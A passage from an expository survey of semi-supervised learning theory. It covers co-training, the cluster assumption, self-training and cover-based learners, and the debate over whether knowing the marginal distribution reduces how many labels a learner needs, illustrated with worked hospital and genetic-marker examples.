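Blum and Mitchell also tested co-training on 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, 22% of them course home pages. They began with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, a classifier using page words and another using link words each added its four most confidently labelled examples to the shared training set. Over five random splits, the combined classifiers' error averaged 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when they trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. The experiment covered one dataset and one category, so it is modest evidence that co-training tolerates some dependence between the views.

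### Clusters that only unlabelled points can resolve

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, gave the first probabilistic formulation of the cluster assumption. The learner estimates the clusters from unlabelled points and gives each cluster a single label by majority vote. As with mixtures, the probability that the vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of labelled points in the cluster. Unlabelled points do not help classify inputs outside the clusters, and Rigollet found an improvement only in part of the excess error.

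Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, ask how far apart clusters must be for unlabelled data to make a difference. They assume that the inputs come from a mixture of densities, each of which is smooth inside a connected region and drops abruptly to zero at its edge. Their learner estimates the density from the n unlabelled points, then links two points if a path of short steps through other unlabelled points joins them and the density changes little along it. The learner puts linked points in the same set.

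In d dimensions, n random points have a typical spacing of n^(−1/d). Singh and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the sets, except close to their edges, if the gap between clusters is larger than a constant times ((log n)²/n)^(1/d). For 100 labels in the unit square, the spacing between labelled points is about 0.1. With a million unlabelled points, the expression for the smallest resolvable gap is about 0.014. If the constants are ignored, there are three cases:

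- With a gap above 0.1, the labelled points alone reveal the clusters, so unlabelled data adds little.
- With a gap between 0.014 and 0.1, only the unlabelled points reveal them.
- With a gap below 0.014, neither sample does.

In the middle range, the semi-supervised learner does almost as well as a "clairvoyant" learner that knows the sets exactly. Its error is higher by at most a term of order 1/n + m((log n)²/n)^(1/d). This term mainly accounts for labelled points so close to the edge of a set that the learner may assign them to the wrong one. If one label is more probable than the other throughout each cluster, the clairvoyant learner's excess error falls exponentially in m, whereas a supervised learner's worst-case error is at least of order m^(−1/d). For the semi-supervised learner to match the exponential rate, the number of unlabelled points must grow exponentially with m.

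The gain can also be large when the target is a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. One example is a target with smoothness 2 in four dimensions, which roughly means that its second derivatives are bounded within each set. With m labels, the squared error falls as m^(−1/2) if unlabelled data is used, but only as m^(−1/4) if it isn't. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 labels would give a squared error of 0.01 with unlabelled data and 0.1 without it.

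This analysis also explains why others had found no faster rate for a fixed family of clustered distributions. If the gap is fixed, a supervised learner eventually has enough labelled points to detect it. The middle range moves as the samples grow, and critics question whether a gain there should count as a better learning rate. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* addresses this objection with fixed families of distributions on which a finite number of unlabelled points improves the rate from 1/√m to 1/m, or even to an exponential rate.

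### Self-training and pretraining

Self-training needs only one view of each input. A learner trains on its labelled examples, predicts labels for the unlabelled points, and then trains again on its own predictions. Merely reproducing those predictions would achieve nothing, so theoretical guarantees rely on further structure. The online notes *Self Training Theory* describe an expansion assumption. Each input has a neighbourhood of slightly altered versions, such as the same scan turned by a few degrees. The assumption is that, for some c > 1, any small enough set S of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood whose probability within that class is at least c times that of S.

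Expansion can correct mistakes, as the following example shows. Suppose c = 1.5 for all sets that make up at most half of a class, and consider only rules that are constant on the neighbourhoods of at least 99% of each class. In each class, let S be the inputs to which a rule gives its less common label. Any neighbour of S outside S has the other label, so the rule is not constant around it. Such neighbours therefore make up at most 1% of the class, but by expansion they have at least half the probability of S. So S makes up at most 2% of the class, and the rule gives the same label to at least 98% of it.

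Suppose the two classes are equally common and the first round of training produced a rule that is wrong on 20% of each. From the rules that are constant on enough neighbourhoods, the learner chooses the one that best matches the first rule's predictions. If the target is one of these rules, it disagrees with the predictions on 20% of inputs. A rule that gives most of one class the wrong label disagrees with them on at least 78% of that class, or 39% of all inputs, so the learner will not choose it. The rule it chooses has an error of at most 2%, without any new labels. This result depends on neighbourhoods rarely crossing from one class to the other, and on the first rule being mostly right on both classes.

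Pretraining uses unlabelled data to learn features, and labels only to train a simple rule on those features. For example, an autoencoder learns to compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. If the learner fixes the features before it sees any labels, ordinary PAC bounds apply to the rule. Linear rules on r features have VC dimension r + 1, so the number of labels needed grows with r rather than with the number of raw measurements. The error can be low only if some linear rule on the features fits the labels well, which accurate reconstruction does not guarantee.

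*Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) connects this setting with the theorem of Singh and colleagues. It assumes that the clusters are a minimum distance apart, and allows several clusters to share a label. The required distance is again of order ((log n)²/n)^(1/d) for n unlabelled points in d dimensions. For a million points, this expression is 0.42 in ten dimensions and 0.014 in two. Features that reduce the number of dimensions but keep the clusters apart would therefore make them much easier to find.

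### Could a supervised learner use the same knowledge?

In these comparisons, the semi-supervised learner has an assumption about the labels that the supervised learner lacks, which could make the comparisons unfair. A supervised learner can use knowledge that concerns the labels alone. But compatibility relates the labels to the marginal distribution, so a supervised learner given the same assumption may still lack information about the distribution.

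In the symptom example, suppose the 100 symptoms form two chains of 50, and every patient has two symptoms that are neighbours in a chain. All 98 such pairs are equally common, and one chain indicates the disease. Both learners know that no patient has symptoms from both chains, but neither knows which symptoms belong together. With 743 unlabelled patients, the semi-supervised learner has at least a 95% chance of seeing every pair, which lets it reconstruct both chains. Six labelled patients will probably include at least one from each chain, which is enough to determine every other patient's label.

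The supervised learner gets the same six labels. It can classify a new patient who shares a symptom with one of the six labelled patients, but about 83% of patients do not. For them it can do little better than guess, so its error is around 40%. It needs about 75 labels to lower its error to 5%, even though it has the same rule about symptoms.

Balcan and Blum use a similar argument to distinguish compatibility from the luckiness functions of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, which rank rules by how well they suit the labelled sample. Let each example be a pair of points with 1,000 coordinates, and assume that a linear boundary never separates the points of a pair. Under any non-degenerate distribution, boundaries that satisfy this assumption can still label 500 random pairs in every possible way, but a larger unlabelled sample may leave so few boundaries that a handful of labels is enough.

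Unlabelled data loses this advantage if the supervised learner already knows the distribution. In the hospital example, a textbook that listed the two chains would be as useful as the 743 unlabelled patients. Balcan and Blum make the same observation about the many PAC results for uniformly distributed inputs, where a learner can generate any number of unlabelled points itself.

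## The case that knowing the distribution helps even without such assumptions

For some hypothesis classes, unlabelled points reduce the number of labels a learner needs without any compatibility assumption, even when every rule in the class may be the target. A marginal distribution can make nearly all the rules in a large class almost interchangeable, and a learner that knows which ones are interchangeable has only a few candidates to test. Dughmi and Pour (2026) note in *Relatively Smart II* that the gains on particular marginals can be substantial.

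### Choosing from a cover

In *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991), Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved that a known-distribution learner can succeed under a marginal D if and only if the class has a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. Their learner works as follows:

1. It uses D to construct an ε/2-cover of the class with as few rules as possible. Let N be their number.
2. It draws m labelled examples.
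3. It returns the rule in the cover that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

The target may be missing from the cover, so the learner cannot insist on a perfect fit. But some rule g in the cover has an error of at most ε/2. Golovnev and colleagues prove that g will probably beat every rule with an error above ε. They use a mistake rate of 2ε/3 on the sample as the dividing line. By a Chernoff bound, g reaches this rate with probability at most e^(−εm/48), and a given bad rule stays at or below it with probability at most e^(−εm/18). The cover contains at most N − 1 bad rules, so the learner returns one of them with probability at most Ne^(−εm/48). This is at most δ when

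m ≥ 48 (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The constant 48 comes from crude estimates. Kulkarni's *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (1989) gives the theorem with 32 instead.

Kulkarni also gives a lower bound from Benedek and Itai's work. If the smallest 2ε-cover has N' rules, every learner needs at least log₂((1 − δ)N') labels, even if it knows D. A largest possible set of rules that are all more than 2ε apart is itself a 2ε-cover, because otherwise another rule could be added, so it has at least N' rules. No output is within ε of two of these rules. Any given m inputs have at most 2^m sequences of labels, so the learner has at most 2^m possible outputs and can succeed on at most 2^m of the rules.

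A learner that chooses from a cover can succeed where a consistent learner fails. In Kulkarni's example, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains the rule that labels everything 1, along with every rule that gives label 1 to only finitely many inputs. If the target labels everything 1, a consistent learner may return the rule that gives label 1 to the points in its sample and 0 to everything else, which has an error of 100%. A learner that knows D can treat all the finite rules as one, since they differ only on a set of probability zero. Two rules then form a cover for any ε, and a single label is enough to choose between them, even though the class has infinite VC dimension.

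Thresholds have covers of the same size under every smooth marginal, so a learner gains little from knowing the marginal. Golovnev and colleagues point out that the 2008 results of Ben-David and colleagues concern either classes of VC dimension at most 1 or marginals whose covers are as large as the VC dimension allows. Those results therefore leave open what happens when a class of high VC dimension has a small cover.

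### One common marker among a million

Suppose a hospital records a million genetic markers for each patient, each present (1) or absent (0). A disease occurs in exactly those patients who have one particular marker, but nobody knows which. Each input is then a string of n = 1,000,000 bits, and rule i labels a string with its ith bit.

The VC dimension of this class is log₂ n, rounded down. With eight markers, for example, the class shatters three patients whose records are 01010101, 00110011 and 00001111. Each marker assigns one bit to each patient, and the eight markers produce all eight three-bit patterns, so every labelling of the three patients matches some marker. With a million markers, the same construction shatters 19 patients. If inputs are drawn uniformly from these 19 records, knowing the distribution doesn't help.

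Golovnev and colleagues consider very different distributions, in which one marker occurs in half of all patients and each of the other 999,999 occurs in 1%, independently of the rest. Any of the million markers may be the common one, so this family contains a million distributions.

Suppose the common marker causes the disease. A supervised learner tests four patients and finds that two are ill. A rare marker fits these results if both ill patients have it and neither healthy patient does. The probability of this is 0.01² × 0.99², or about 1 in 10,200, so about 98 rare markers will fit by chance, alongside the true cause.

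The four records do not show which of these 99 markers is the cause. If the learner picks one at random, it will almost certainly pick one of the 98 rare markers, which are independent of the disease, so its error will be 50%. It does better by using all 99, because a new patient with none of them must be healthy, and the best prediction for anyone else is that they are ill. But about 63% of healthy patients have at least one rare marker, so the error is still 31%.

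Each additional ill patient eliminates about 99% of the remaining rare markers, whereas a healthy patient eliminates only about 1%. With this method, a learner that knows the family but not the common marker needs 11 labels for an error of at most 1% at 95% confidence, or 19 if there are 10¹² markers. The number of labels grows logarithmically with the number of markers.

The records of 40 untested patients are enough to find the common marker, which will appear in about 20 of them. The chance that it appears in fewer than ten is about 3 in 10,000, and the chance that any rare marker appears in ten or more is below 1 in 100,000.

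These records show that predicting everyone is healthy would be wrong for only 1% of patients if a rare marker causes the disease, but for many more if the common marker does. The learner therefore needs just two candidates, the common marker and the rule that labels everyone 0. This holds even though the records do not make the common marker any more likely to be the cause.

The learner uses the common marker if it fits all the test results, and otherwise predicts 0 for everyone. If the common marker is the cause, this rule is always right. If a rare marker is the cause, the common marker matches each test result with probability 1/2, so it matches all five by chance about 3% of the time. Five labels are therefore enough for an error of at most 1% at 95% confidence, whichever marker is the cause. Five would also be enough with 10¹² markers, although the learner would need more untested patients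 to identify the common one.

Golovnev and colleagues prove a general version of this gap. Let p be the frequency of the rare markers, with p below 1/4. Any supervised learner with at most

ln n / (3 ln(1/p))

labels has an error above 1/16 with probability above 1/16, for some distribution in the family and some target. For a learner that knows the distribution, the number of labels needed for an error of 4p does not depend on n. The proof of the lower bound requires n ≥ 600/p³, which is 600 million markers for p = 0.01, so the hospital's million markers only illustrate the theorem.

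The advantage also depends on the accuracy required. Any two rare markers disagree on 1.98% of patients, so even a learner that knows the distribution must find out which rare marker is the cause to get the error down to 0.5%. With a million markers, it needs at least 20 labels to do this, by Kulkarni's lower bound.

### A family that defeats every supervised learner

Darnstädt and colleagues had published a stronger result in 2013, using a family of distributions whose covers stay small at every accuracy. The inputs are bit strings of any finite length. Rule i again returns the ith bit, or 0 if the string is too short, and the class also contains the rule that always returns 0. This class closely resembles one that Richard Dudley and colleagues used in 1994.

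In each distribution, all strings have the same length n and their bits are independent. The bits have n different frequencies of being 1, namely

p_i = 1 / log₂(3 + i), for i = 1, 2, …, n.

The first frequency is 1/2, the 5th is 1/3 and the 13th is 1/4. The 1,021st is 1/10, and the frequency falls to 1/20 only after more than a million bits. For every length n, the family contains a distribution for each way of assigning the n frequencies to the n positions.

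A learner that knows the distribution can replace every coordinate with frequency at most ε/2 by the rule that always returns 0. Fewer than 2^(2/ε) coordinates have a higher frequency, however long the strings are. For ε = 0.1, this means a cover of about a million rules even if the strings have 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The logarithm of the cover size is of order 1/ε, so Benedek and Itai's theorem gives a label complexity of order

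1/ε² + log(1/δ)/ε.

A semi-supervised learner can match this order without knowing the distribution. It counts how often each coordinate is 1 in its unlabelled strings and keeps only those that are 1 often enough. With on the order of log(n/δ)/ε unlabelled strings, it will probably keep every coordinate with frequency at least ε/2 and discard every coordinate with frequency at most ε/8. Coordinates in between may be kept or discarded, but at most 2^(8/ε) rules remain.

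For a supervised learner, no finite number of labels is enough for the whole family. This is true for every ε below 1/2 and every δ below 1, so it rules out even an error of 49% with a 1% chance of success. The proof is a game between the learner and an adversary:

1. The adversary chooses a very large n and assigns the frequencies to the positions at random. The target is the coordinate with frequency 1/2, so the labels look like fair coin flips.
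2. The learner receives m labelled strings. Written below one another, they form a table with n columns, and the target's column is identical to the column of labels. The frequencies fall so slowly that, if n is large enough, a huge number of other columns will probably match the labels too.
3. The adversary even tells the learner which frequencies occur among the matching columns, but not which column has which frequency. By symmetry, every matching column is then equally likely to be the target.
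4. To label a new string, the learner can use only the number of 1s in the matching positions. This number is the target's bit plus the sum of a great many other bits, which hides the target's bit almost completely.

The learner's best strategy is to predict 1 if the total exceeds the most likely value of the sum of the other bits. This prediction depends on the true label only when the sum of the other bits equals its most likely value. If that sum has a standard deviation of 100, this happens about 0.4% of the time, so the learner is wrong on 49.8% of new strings. By increasing n, the adversary can bring the error arbitrarily close to 50%, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

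This works only if the strings are very long. With 100 labels, half of them 1, they need about 2^440 bits before we can expect even two wrong coordinates to fit. The impossibility also concerns the family as a whole, in that no fixed number of labels works for every n. A supervised learner can read n off its first input and then use the finite-class bound to calculate that about (ln n + ln(1/δ))/ε labels are enough.

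The number of strings the semi-supervised learner needs also grows with log n, but the extra strings don't have to be labelled.

Infinite VC dimension is not essential to the example. Darnstädt and colleagues prove the same result for the sequence of classes with exactly n coordinates, each of which has finite VC dimension. Here the semi-supervised learner does not even have to assume that the distribution belongs to the family. It succeeds under every marginal, and on those in the family its label complexity has the lower order above. The proof uses a theorem of Balcan and Blum's with every rule counted as fully compatible. For any class of VC dimension d, on the order of

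(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

unlabelled points let a learner exploit a small cover without knowing D. The number of labels then depends on the size of an ε/6-cover in the same way as in Benedek and Itai's theorem.

### Limits on the gain

Darnstädt and colleagues also bound how much knowing the distribution can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a finite class H contains the rules that label everything 0 and everything 1. Then a single supervised learner, used for all marginals, needs at most on the order of ln|H| times as many labels to reach error 2ε as the best learner that knows the distribution needs to reach error ε. For a class of finite VC dimension d, the factor is of order d log(1/ε).

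The proof for finite classes shows why the supervised learner is allowed twice the error. Under a given marginal, let r be the smallest distance between two rules in H that is at least 2ε. No two rules in H are at a distance in [2ε, r), so any rule in H with error below r has error below 2ε. A consistent learner can bring its error below r with (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/r labels. A learner that knows the marginal still needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/r labels, by the same two-rule argument that gives the log(1/δ)/ε lower bound. The ratio of these two label counts is of order ln|H|.

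If r is close to 1, two rules disagree on almost every input, and a few labels may be enough to tell them apart. The supervised learner then returns whichever constant rule matches the majority of its labels, so the theorem requires the class to contain both constant rules. The learner cannot calculate r without knowing the marginal, so it uses the size of its sample to decide what to return. It returns a consistent rule if it has enough labels to guarantee an error below 15/16, and a constant rule otherwise.

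Darnstädt and colleagues did not know whether these limits were tight, and *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* notes that they gave no example that reaches them. Golovnev and colleagues gave one. For n coordinates, ln|H| is ln n and the VC dimension is about log₂ n, and their family has a gap of the same order, log n, at a fixed accuracy. Adding the two constant rules to the class would not change the order of the gap.

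A class can have a large VC dimension and still gain little from knowing the distribution. Golovnev and colleagues prove this for the class of all functions on a finite set of inputs. For every marginal distribution, any consistent supervised learner reaches error 2ε with confidence 1 − 2δ using no more labels than the best learner that knows the distribution needs for error ε with confidence 1 − δ.

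The argument depends on the probability Z that a new input is missing from the labelled sample. A consistent learner makes mistakes only on such inputs, so its error is at most Z. Reversing any target's labels on all the missing inputs gives another function in the class that fits the sample equally well. Every prediction on a missing input is wrong for one of these two targets, so any learner has an error of at least Z/2 on one of them. Knowing D doesn't help the learner decide which target is the real one.

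This larger class contains all the coordinate rules, so adding rules to a class can remove the benefit of knowing the distribution. If the hospital considers only single markers, it can ignore the rare ones with little loss of accuracy. But if any combination of markers might cause the disease, knowing how common each marker is doesn't help the hospital predict the disease in patients with new combinations.

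Darnstädt and colleagues stress that coordinate rules belong to many popular classes, including half-spaces and decision lists. But the gap for a subclass need not carry over to the full class, which limits what the coordinate example implies about practical classes. For half-spaces, parities, and "and" or "or" combinations of n bits, the VC dimension is of order n. Golovnev and colleagues could say only that the gap for these classes lies between a constant and order n.

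### Which versions of the 2008 conjecture survive

In their Conjecture 4, Ben-David and colleagues allowed each class its own constant factor but held both learners to the same error. Darnstädt and colleagues summed up their own result in their conference slides: "The conjecture is false." Whether a version of it holds depends on which classes it covers and which errors it compares:

| Version of Conjecture 4 | Status |
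|---|---|
| Every class has its own constant, including classes of infinite VC dimension | False: coordinates of strings of any length are a counterexample |
| One constant works for all classes of finite VC dimension | False: the gap for n coordinates grows without limit |
| Each class has its own constant, and both learners must reach error ε | False in general, even for simple classes |
| Each finite class has its own constant, and the supervised learner may have error 2ε | True for classes that contain both constant rules, with a constant of order ln\|H\| |
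| Each class of finite VC dimension has its own constant, and the supervised learner may have error 2ε | Proved for classes that contain both constant rules, except for an extra factor of log(1/ε) |

The versions that hold are weaker than they sound, because their "constant" is of order ln|H|, which is about 14 for a million rules and about 690 for 2^1,000 rules. Ben-David and colleagues had factors like 2 in mind. Their theorems about the real line are correct, but they were wrong to expect other classes to behave similarly.

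Both papers leave the agnostic setting open. For classes of infinite VC dimension, however, the same example also refutes Conjecture 5, the agnostic version. Even with noisy labels, a learner that knows the marginal can choose from a cover of N rules using on the order of (log N + log(1/δ))/ε² labels. One finite bound on that number holds for every distribution in the family of Darnstädt and colleagues. A supervised learner in the agnostic setting must also handle noiseless targets, and for those no finite number of labels is enough.

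## How the worst-case limits and the large gains can both be true

The hospital with a million genetic markers can get two different answers about the value of knowing the distribution. If every patient has one of the 19 records that the markers shatter, the knowledge doesn't help. If one marker is common and the rest are rare, five labels do the work of eleven. Both answers concern the same class of rules, so a claim about unlabelled data means little until it specifies which marginals count and what each learner receives. The main comparisons give these results:

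| Comparison | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| Any marginal may occur, and each learner faces the one that is worst for it | None in order of magnitude |
| One supervised learner competes, on each marginal separately, with a learner built for that marginal | A factor of order ln\|H\| for a finite class with both constant rules, if the supervised learner may have error 2ε |
| The marginal comes from a restricted family, and one learner knows it exactly | Unlimited |
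| The marginal comes from a restricted family, and one learner draws as many unlabelled points as that marginal requires | Unlimited |
| The same, but the number of labels determines the number of unlabelled points in advance | A faster learning rate, but no success where every supervised learner fails |

The factor ln|H| is itself a worst case. Darnstädt and colleagues describe a 2011 result by Darnstädt and Simon, who constructed a single supervised learner for any finite class. On the vast majority of combinations of target and marginal, this learner needs at most a constant factor more labels than the best learner that knows the marginal. The coordinate rules show that there must be exceptions.

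The gain from unlabelled data also depends on whether both learners may use the same assumptions. In co-training with independent views, a semi-supervised learner needs only one label. Darnstädt (2015), in *An Investigation on the Power of Unlabeled Data*, gave a supervised learner the same views and independence assumption, and found that the number of labels it needs is proportional to √(1/ε), compared with 1/ε in the standard setting. Ignoring other factors, that is 100 labels instead of 10,000 for ε = 0.0001. Much of the saving therefore comes from the assumption, and the rest comes from unlabelled data.

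### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

Benedek and Itai's learner needs a finite cover for the marginal it is given. In 1991 they conjectured that a supervised learner could succeed without being given the marginal if a single bound on cover size held for every marginal in the family. Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues refuted this in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability* (1994) with a class that is learnable under each distribution in a family when that distribution is known, but not when it is unknown.

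Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, give a similar counterexample with a complete proof. In their example, an input is in effect an endless questionnaire, on which the answer to each question is yes, no or blank. Rule i gives label 1 if the answer to question i is yes, and 0 otherwise. The family contains one marginal D_i for each i. Under D_i, everyone answers question i, and half of them say yes. Any other question j gets a yes with probability

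p_j = 1/log₂(j + 255),

a no with the same probability, and otherwise a blank. This probability is 1/8 for the first question and 1/10 for the 769th, and it falls to 1/20 only after about a million questions.

A learner that knows i needs only two candidates to reach an error of 12.5%, rule i and the rule that always returns 0. Every other rule gives label 1 to at most 12.5% of all inputs, so the rule that always returns 0 is close enough to replace it. Five labels are enough to choose between the two candidates at 95% confidence, as with the common genetic marker. Smaller errors require more candidates, but their number has a finite limit that is the same for every i.

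Suppose that rule i is the target and the learner does not know i. After m labels, it can look for a question whose answers match all the labels, with no blanks. Question i passes this test, but any other question j also passes with probability p_j^m. These probabilities fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, so infinitely many wrong questions pass. With ten labels, we can expect the first wrong match only after about 2^58 questions, but the questionnaire is infinite. On a new questionnaire, infinitely many of the matching questions have a yes and infinitely many have a no, so the learner has to guess the label.

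To turn this into a proof, Hopkins and colleagues pick i at random from the first n questions, with probability proportional to p_i^m. Given the sample, every matching question is then equally likely to be the target.

Unlabelled questionnaires do not solve the problem if the learner has to decide in advance how many to draw. A single blank rules a question out, but after any given number of questionnaires, infinitely many wrong questions still have no blank. The learner could easily check one question chosen beforehand, since the chance that a wrong question has no blank in ten questionnaires is at most about one in a million. But it cannot check all the questions at once. In the terms of Hopkins and colleagues, it can estimate most disagreement distances correctly but cannot identify which estimates are correct.

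This difficulty disappears when any marginal may occur. Hopkins and colleagues prove that a class is then learnable only if unlabelled points give good estimates of all the distances at once. For restricted families of marginals, nobody has found a general condition that separates the learnable cases from the rest.

The original proof by Dudley and colleagues covered only proper learners, which must return a rule from the class. Darnstädt and colleagues explain that the target in this proof labels practically every input 1, but the constant rule is outside the class, so a proper learner can't return it. In the questionnaire example, a constant rule would be wrong half the time. Darnstädt and colleagues add that the original class remains unlearnable even with a finite unlabelled sample.

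### Discarding labels

Suppose a semi-supervised learner succeeds with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled points. A supervised learner with 10,100 labelled examples can match it by discarding 10,000 of the labels and following the same procedure. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Christina Göpfert and colleagues use this argument to prove that a finite number of unlabelled points cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable.

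Let L(m, u) be the lowest average excess error that any learner can guarantee on a given set of problems, with m labels and u unlabelled points. The excess error is the error beyond that of the best rule in the class. Discarding labels shows that

L(m + u, 0) ≤ L(m, u).

Let u(m) be the number of unlabelled points that come with m labels. If L(m, u(m)) tends to zero as m grows, the inequality implies that L(m, 0) does too, because extra labels never make the best guarantee worse. So a supervised learner can also solve the problem, though it may need far more labels.

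In this sense, an unlabelled point never helps more than a labelled one. Suppose the supervised error falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of labels. Going from 100 labels to 10,100 then reduces the error about tenfold, so adding 10,000 unlabelled points to 100 labels can reduce it by no more than that, up to a constant. Improving the rate from 1/√m to 1/m takes at least on the order of m² unlabelled points.

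The theorem does not apply to a learner that receives the marginal itself. Mey and Loog describe a 2013 example by Partha Niyogi. In a slightly simplified version, all inputs lie on a closed loop in the plane, and one stretch of the loop has label 1. If a learner knows the loop, it only has to find the two ends of this stretch. A supervised learner does not know the loop, and for any finite set of labelled points, some loop passes through all the 1s before it reaches the 0s. With enough unlabelled points, a learner could trace any particular loop, but loops can be arbitrarily intricate, so no fixed number of points is enough for all of them.

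### The infinite gap of 2013

Darnstädt and colleagues found an infinite gap between supervised and semi-supervised learners in a setting where neither is told the marginal. Their semi-supervised learner uses a finite number of unlabelled strings, so the result seems to contradict the simulation argument.

It does not, because the number of unlabelled strings needed depends on the unknown marginal. The learner learns the string length n from its first string, then draws a number of unlabelled strings that grows with log n. A single finite bound on the number of labels holds for the whole family, but no such bound holds for unlabelled strings. For any fixed function u(m), an adversary can choose n so large that even m + u(m) labelled strings would be too few. By the simulation argument, m labelled and u(m) unlabelled strings are then also too few.

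For any given n, a supervised learner can learn from a number of labelled strings that also grows only with log n. The gap is therefore infinite if only labelled strings are counted, but it mostly disappears for long strings once unlabelled ones are included.

The same holds for the questionnaires if the learner may keep drawing unlabelled ones. It can accept question j if the first log₄(j(j + 1)/δ) questionnaires, rounded up, contain no blank for that question. A wrong question passes this test with probability at most δ/(j(j + 1)), and these probabilities sum to at most δ. With δ = 0.05, if the right question is number 1,000,000, the learner finds it after 23 questionnaires. The required number grows without limit as the right question's number, i, increases, so PAC learning is still impossible because it requires one sample size for the whole family.

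### Conditions for a fair comparison

Göpfert and colleagues argue that earlier claims about faster learning rates favoured the semi-supervised learner in one way or another. They propose a stricter comparison:

- The unlabelled sample is finite, and its size is a fixed function of the number of labels.
- Both learners face the same set of problems, which does not change as the samples grow.
- The best semi-supervised learner competes with the best supervised learner, each on its own worst problem. An error bound for one semi-supervised method is not enough without a lower bound for all supervised learners.
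- The ratio L(m, u(m))/L(m, 0) tends to zero, so an improvement by a constant factor does not count.

Castelli and Cover's 1995 result and Niyogi's loop both fail the first condition because the learner knows the marginal. Singh, Nowak and Zhu's work on clusters mostly fails the second, because the range of cluster gaps where unlabelled data is helpful shifts as the samples grow. Göpfert and colleagues put the coordinate family in the same group, since the strings may be longer when the learner has more unlabelled points. Rigollet's analysis of clusters gives an upper bound for a semi-supervised method but no matching lower bound for supervised learners.

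In one case, Singh and colleagues obtain a faster rate on a fixed set of problems by assuming a minimum gap between clusters. Göpfert and colleagues accept that this improves the rate but consider the assumption restrictive, because it makes the relevant features of the marginal distribution easy to estimate. They wanted to know whether unlabelled data could improve the rate even when those features can't be estimated reliably.

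### An example with two inputs

They answer this with a problem that has only two possible inputs. Suppose a hospital sees two types of patient, A and B. The more common type makes up a fraction 1/2 + β of patients and has label 1 with probability 1/2 + α. The less common type has label 1 with probability 1/2 − α. The best rule gives label 1 to the more common type and 0 to the other, and the opposite rule has an error 2α higher.

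A learner given the marginal can determine the best rule without seeing any labels, whereas a supervised learner's excess error falls only as 1/√m. If α and β can be any positive numbers below 1/2, adding u(m) unlabelled points doesn't improve this rate for any function u, even though the semi-supervised learner only has to find out which type is more common.

Suppose the learner has 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled points, the more common type makes up 50.12% of patients, and 51.25% of patients of that type have label 1. Then neither the counts nor the labels reliably show which type is more common. Whether A or B is more common, there are only two possibilities, and in at least one of them any given learner chooses the wrong rule at least a quarter of the time, for an average excess error of at least 0.6%. More unlabelled points would reveal the more common type here, but any fixed number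 of them would be too few if β were small enough.

One possible remedy is to require β to be at least 1/√m. With m² unlabelled points, the excess error is then at most e^(−2m), while the supervised error is still of order 1/√m. However, the set of problems then changes as m grows. Requiring β to exceed some constant keeps the set fixed, but also lets a supervised learner converge exponentially fast.

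Göpfert and colleagues instead set α = β, so that the types are hard to tell apart only when confusing them costs little. The learner ignores all labels and gives label 1 to the type it sees more often among all N = m + u points. By Hoeffding's inequality, it picks the wrong type with probability at most e^(−2α²N), so its average excess error is at most

2α e^(−2α²N) ≤ 0.61/√N,

where the worst case is α = 1/(2√N). With 100 points this bound is 6.1%, and with another 10,000 unlabelled points it falls to 0.6%. A supervised learner's rate is still 1/√m, because for α of order 1/√m neither the labels nor the counts in its sample are reliable.

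The semi-supervised rate now depends on how fast u(m) grows. With m² unlabelled points it is 1/m, and with exponentially many it is e^(−cm) for some c > 0. For c = 0.1, the bound requires about 180 million unlabelled points for 100 labels and about 87 quadrillion for 200. The learner never uses the labels, so this rate does not measure their value, and the number of labels only sets the size of the unlabelled sample.

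Göpfert and colleagues construct a problem in which labels matter by mixing this one with an ordinary realisable problem. For example, half the inputs are patients of type A or B, and the other half belong to a threshold problem, where the error falls as 1/m with or without unlabelled points. The slower half determines the overall rate, which for a supervised learner is 1/√m because of the two types. With at least m² unlabelled points, the rate improves to 1/m. More unlabelled points can't improve it further, because the threshold problem still requires labels.

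With α = β, a learner can do well even if it often misjudges which type is more common. Hopkins and colleagues give another example in which good predictions don't require much knowledge of the marginal. Each input is a copy of an unknown n-bit pattern with each bit flipped independently with probability 1%, and the target returns one of the input's bits. A learner can reach an error of 1% by always predicting the majority label, which takes only a few labels to find. But for very large n, it needs on the order of log n inputs before it can reliably name half of the pattern's bits without a mistake.

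### Gains that the conditions exclude

Göpfert and colleagues call their definition "rather restrictive". Under it, an improvement in error from d/m to 1/m does not count for any fixed VC dimension d, even if d is a million.

For classes of finite VC dimension, this excludes essentially all gains that do not depend on a link between the labels and the marginal. In the realisable setting, Darnstädt and colleagues had already limited such gains to a factor of order d log(1/ε) for classes that contain both constant rules. For noisy labels, Göpfert and colleagues prove a similar limit with a biased-coin argument like the one Ben-David and colleagues used for thresholds. They apply it to the region where two rules in the class disagree. Under a mild condition on the two rules, the excess error falls no faster than 1/√m, even if the learner knows the marginal. In 2008, Ben-David and colleagues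 were nearly right about the rates for classes of finite VC dimension, although the constant factors can be much larger than they expected.

The conditions are reasonable for claims about learning rates, but too strict as a test of whether unlabelled data is useful. A hospital with 100 labelled scans and 10,000 unlabelled ones has a fixed problem and a fixed sample size. If the unlabelled scans let it manage with a tenth of the labels, it saves the same radiologist time whether or not the ratio tends to zero as m grows. The results of Singh and colleagues may also be more useful to the hospital than a rate, because they indicate how wide a gap between clusters its sample can resolve.

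In another respect the conditions are lenient, because u(m) can grow at any speed. A method that needs 87 quadrillion unlabelled points for 200 labels still meets them. Göpfert and colleagues describe their examples as artificial and leave open whether problems that meet the conditions arise naturally.

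## Whether unlabelled data can show that a learner's error will be low

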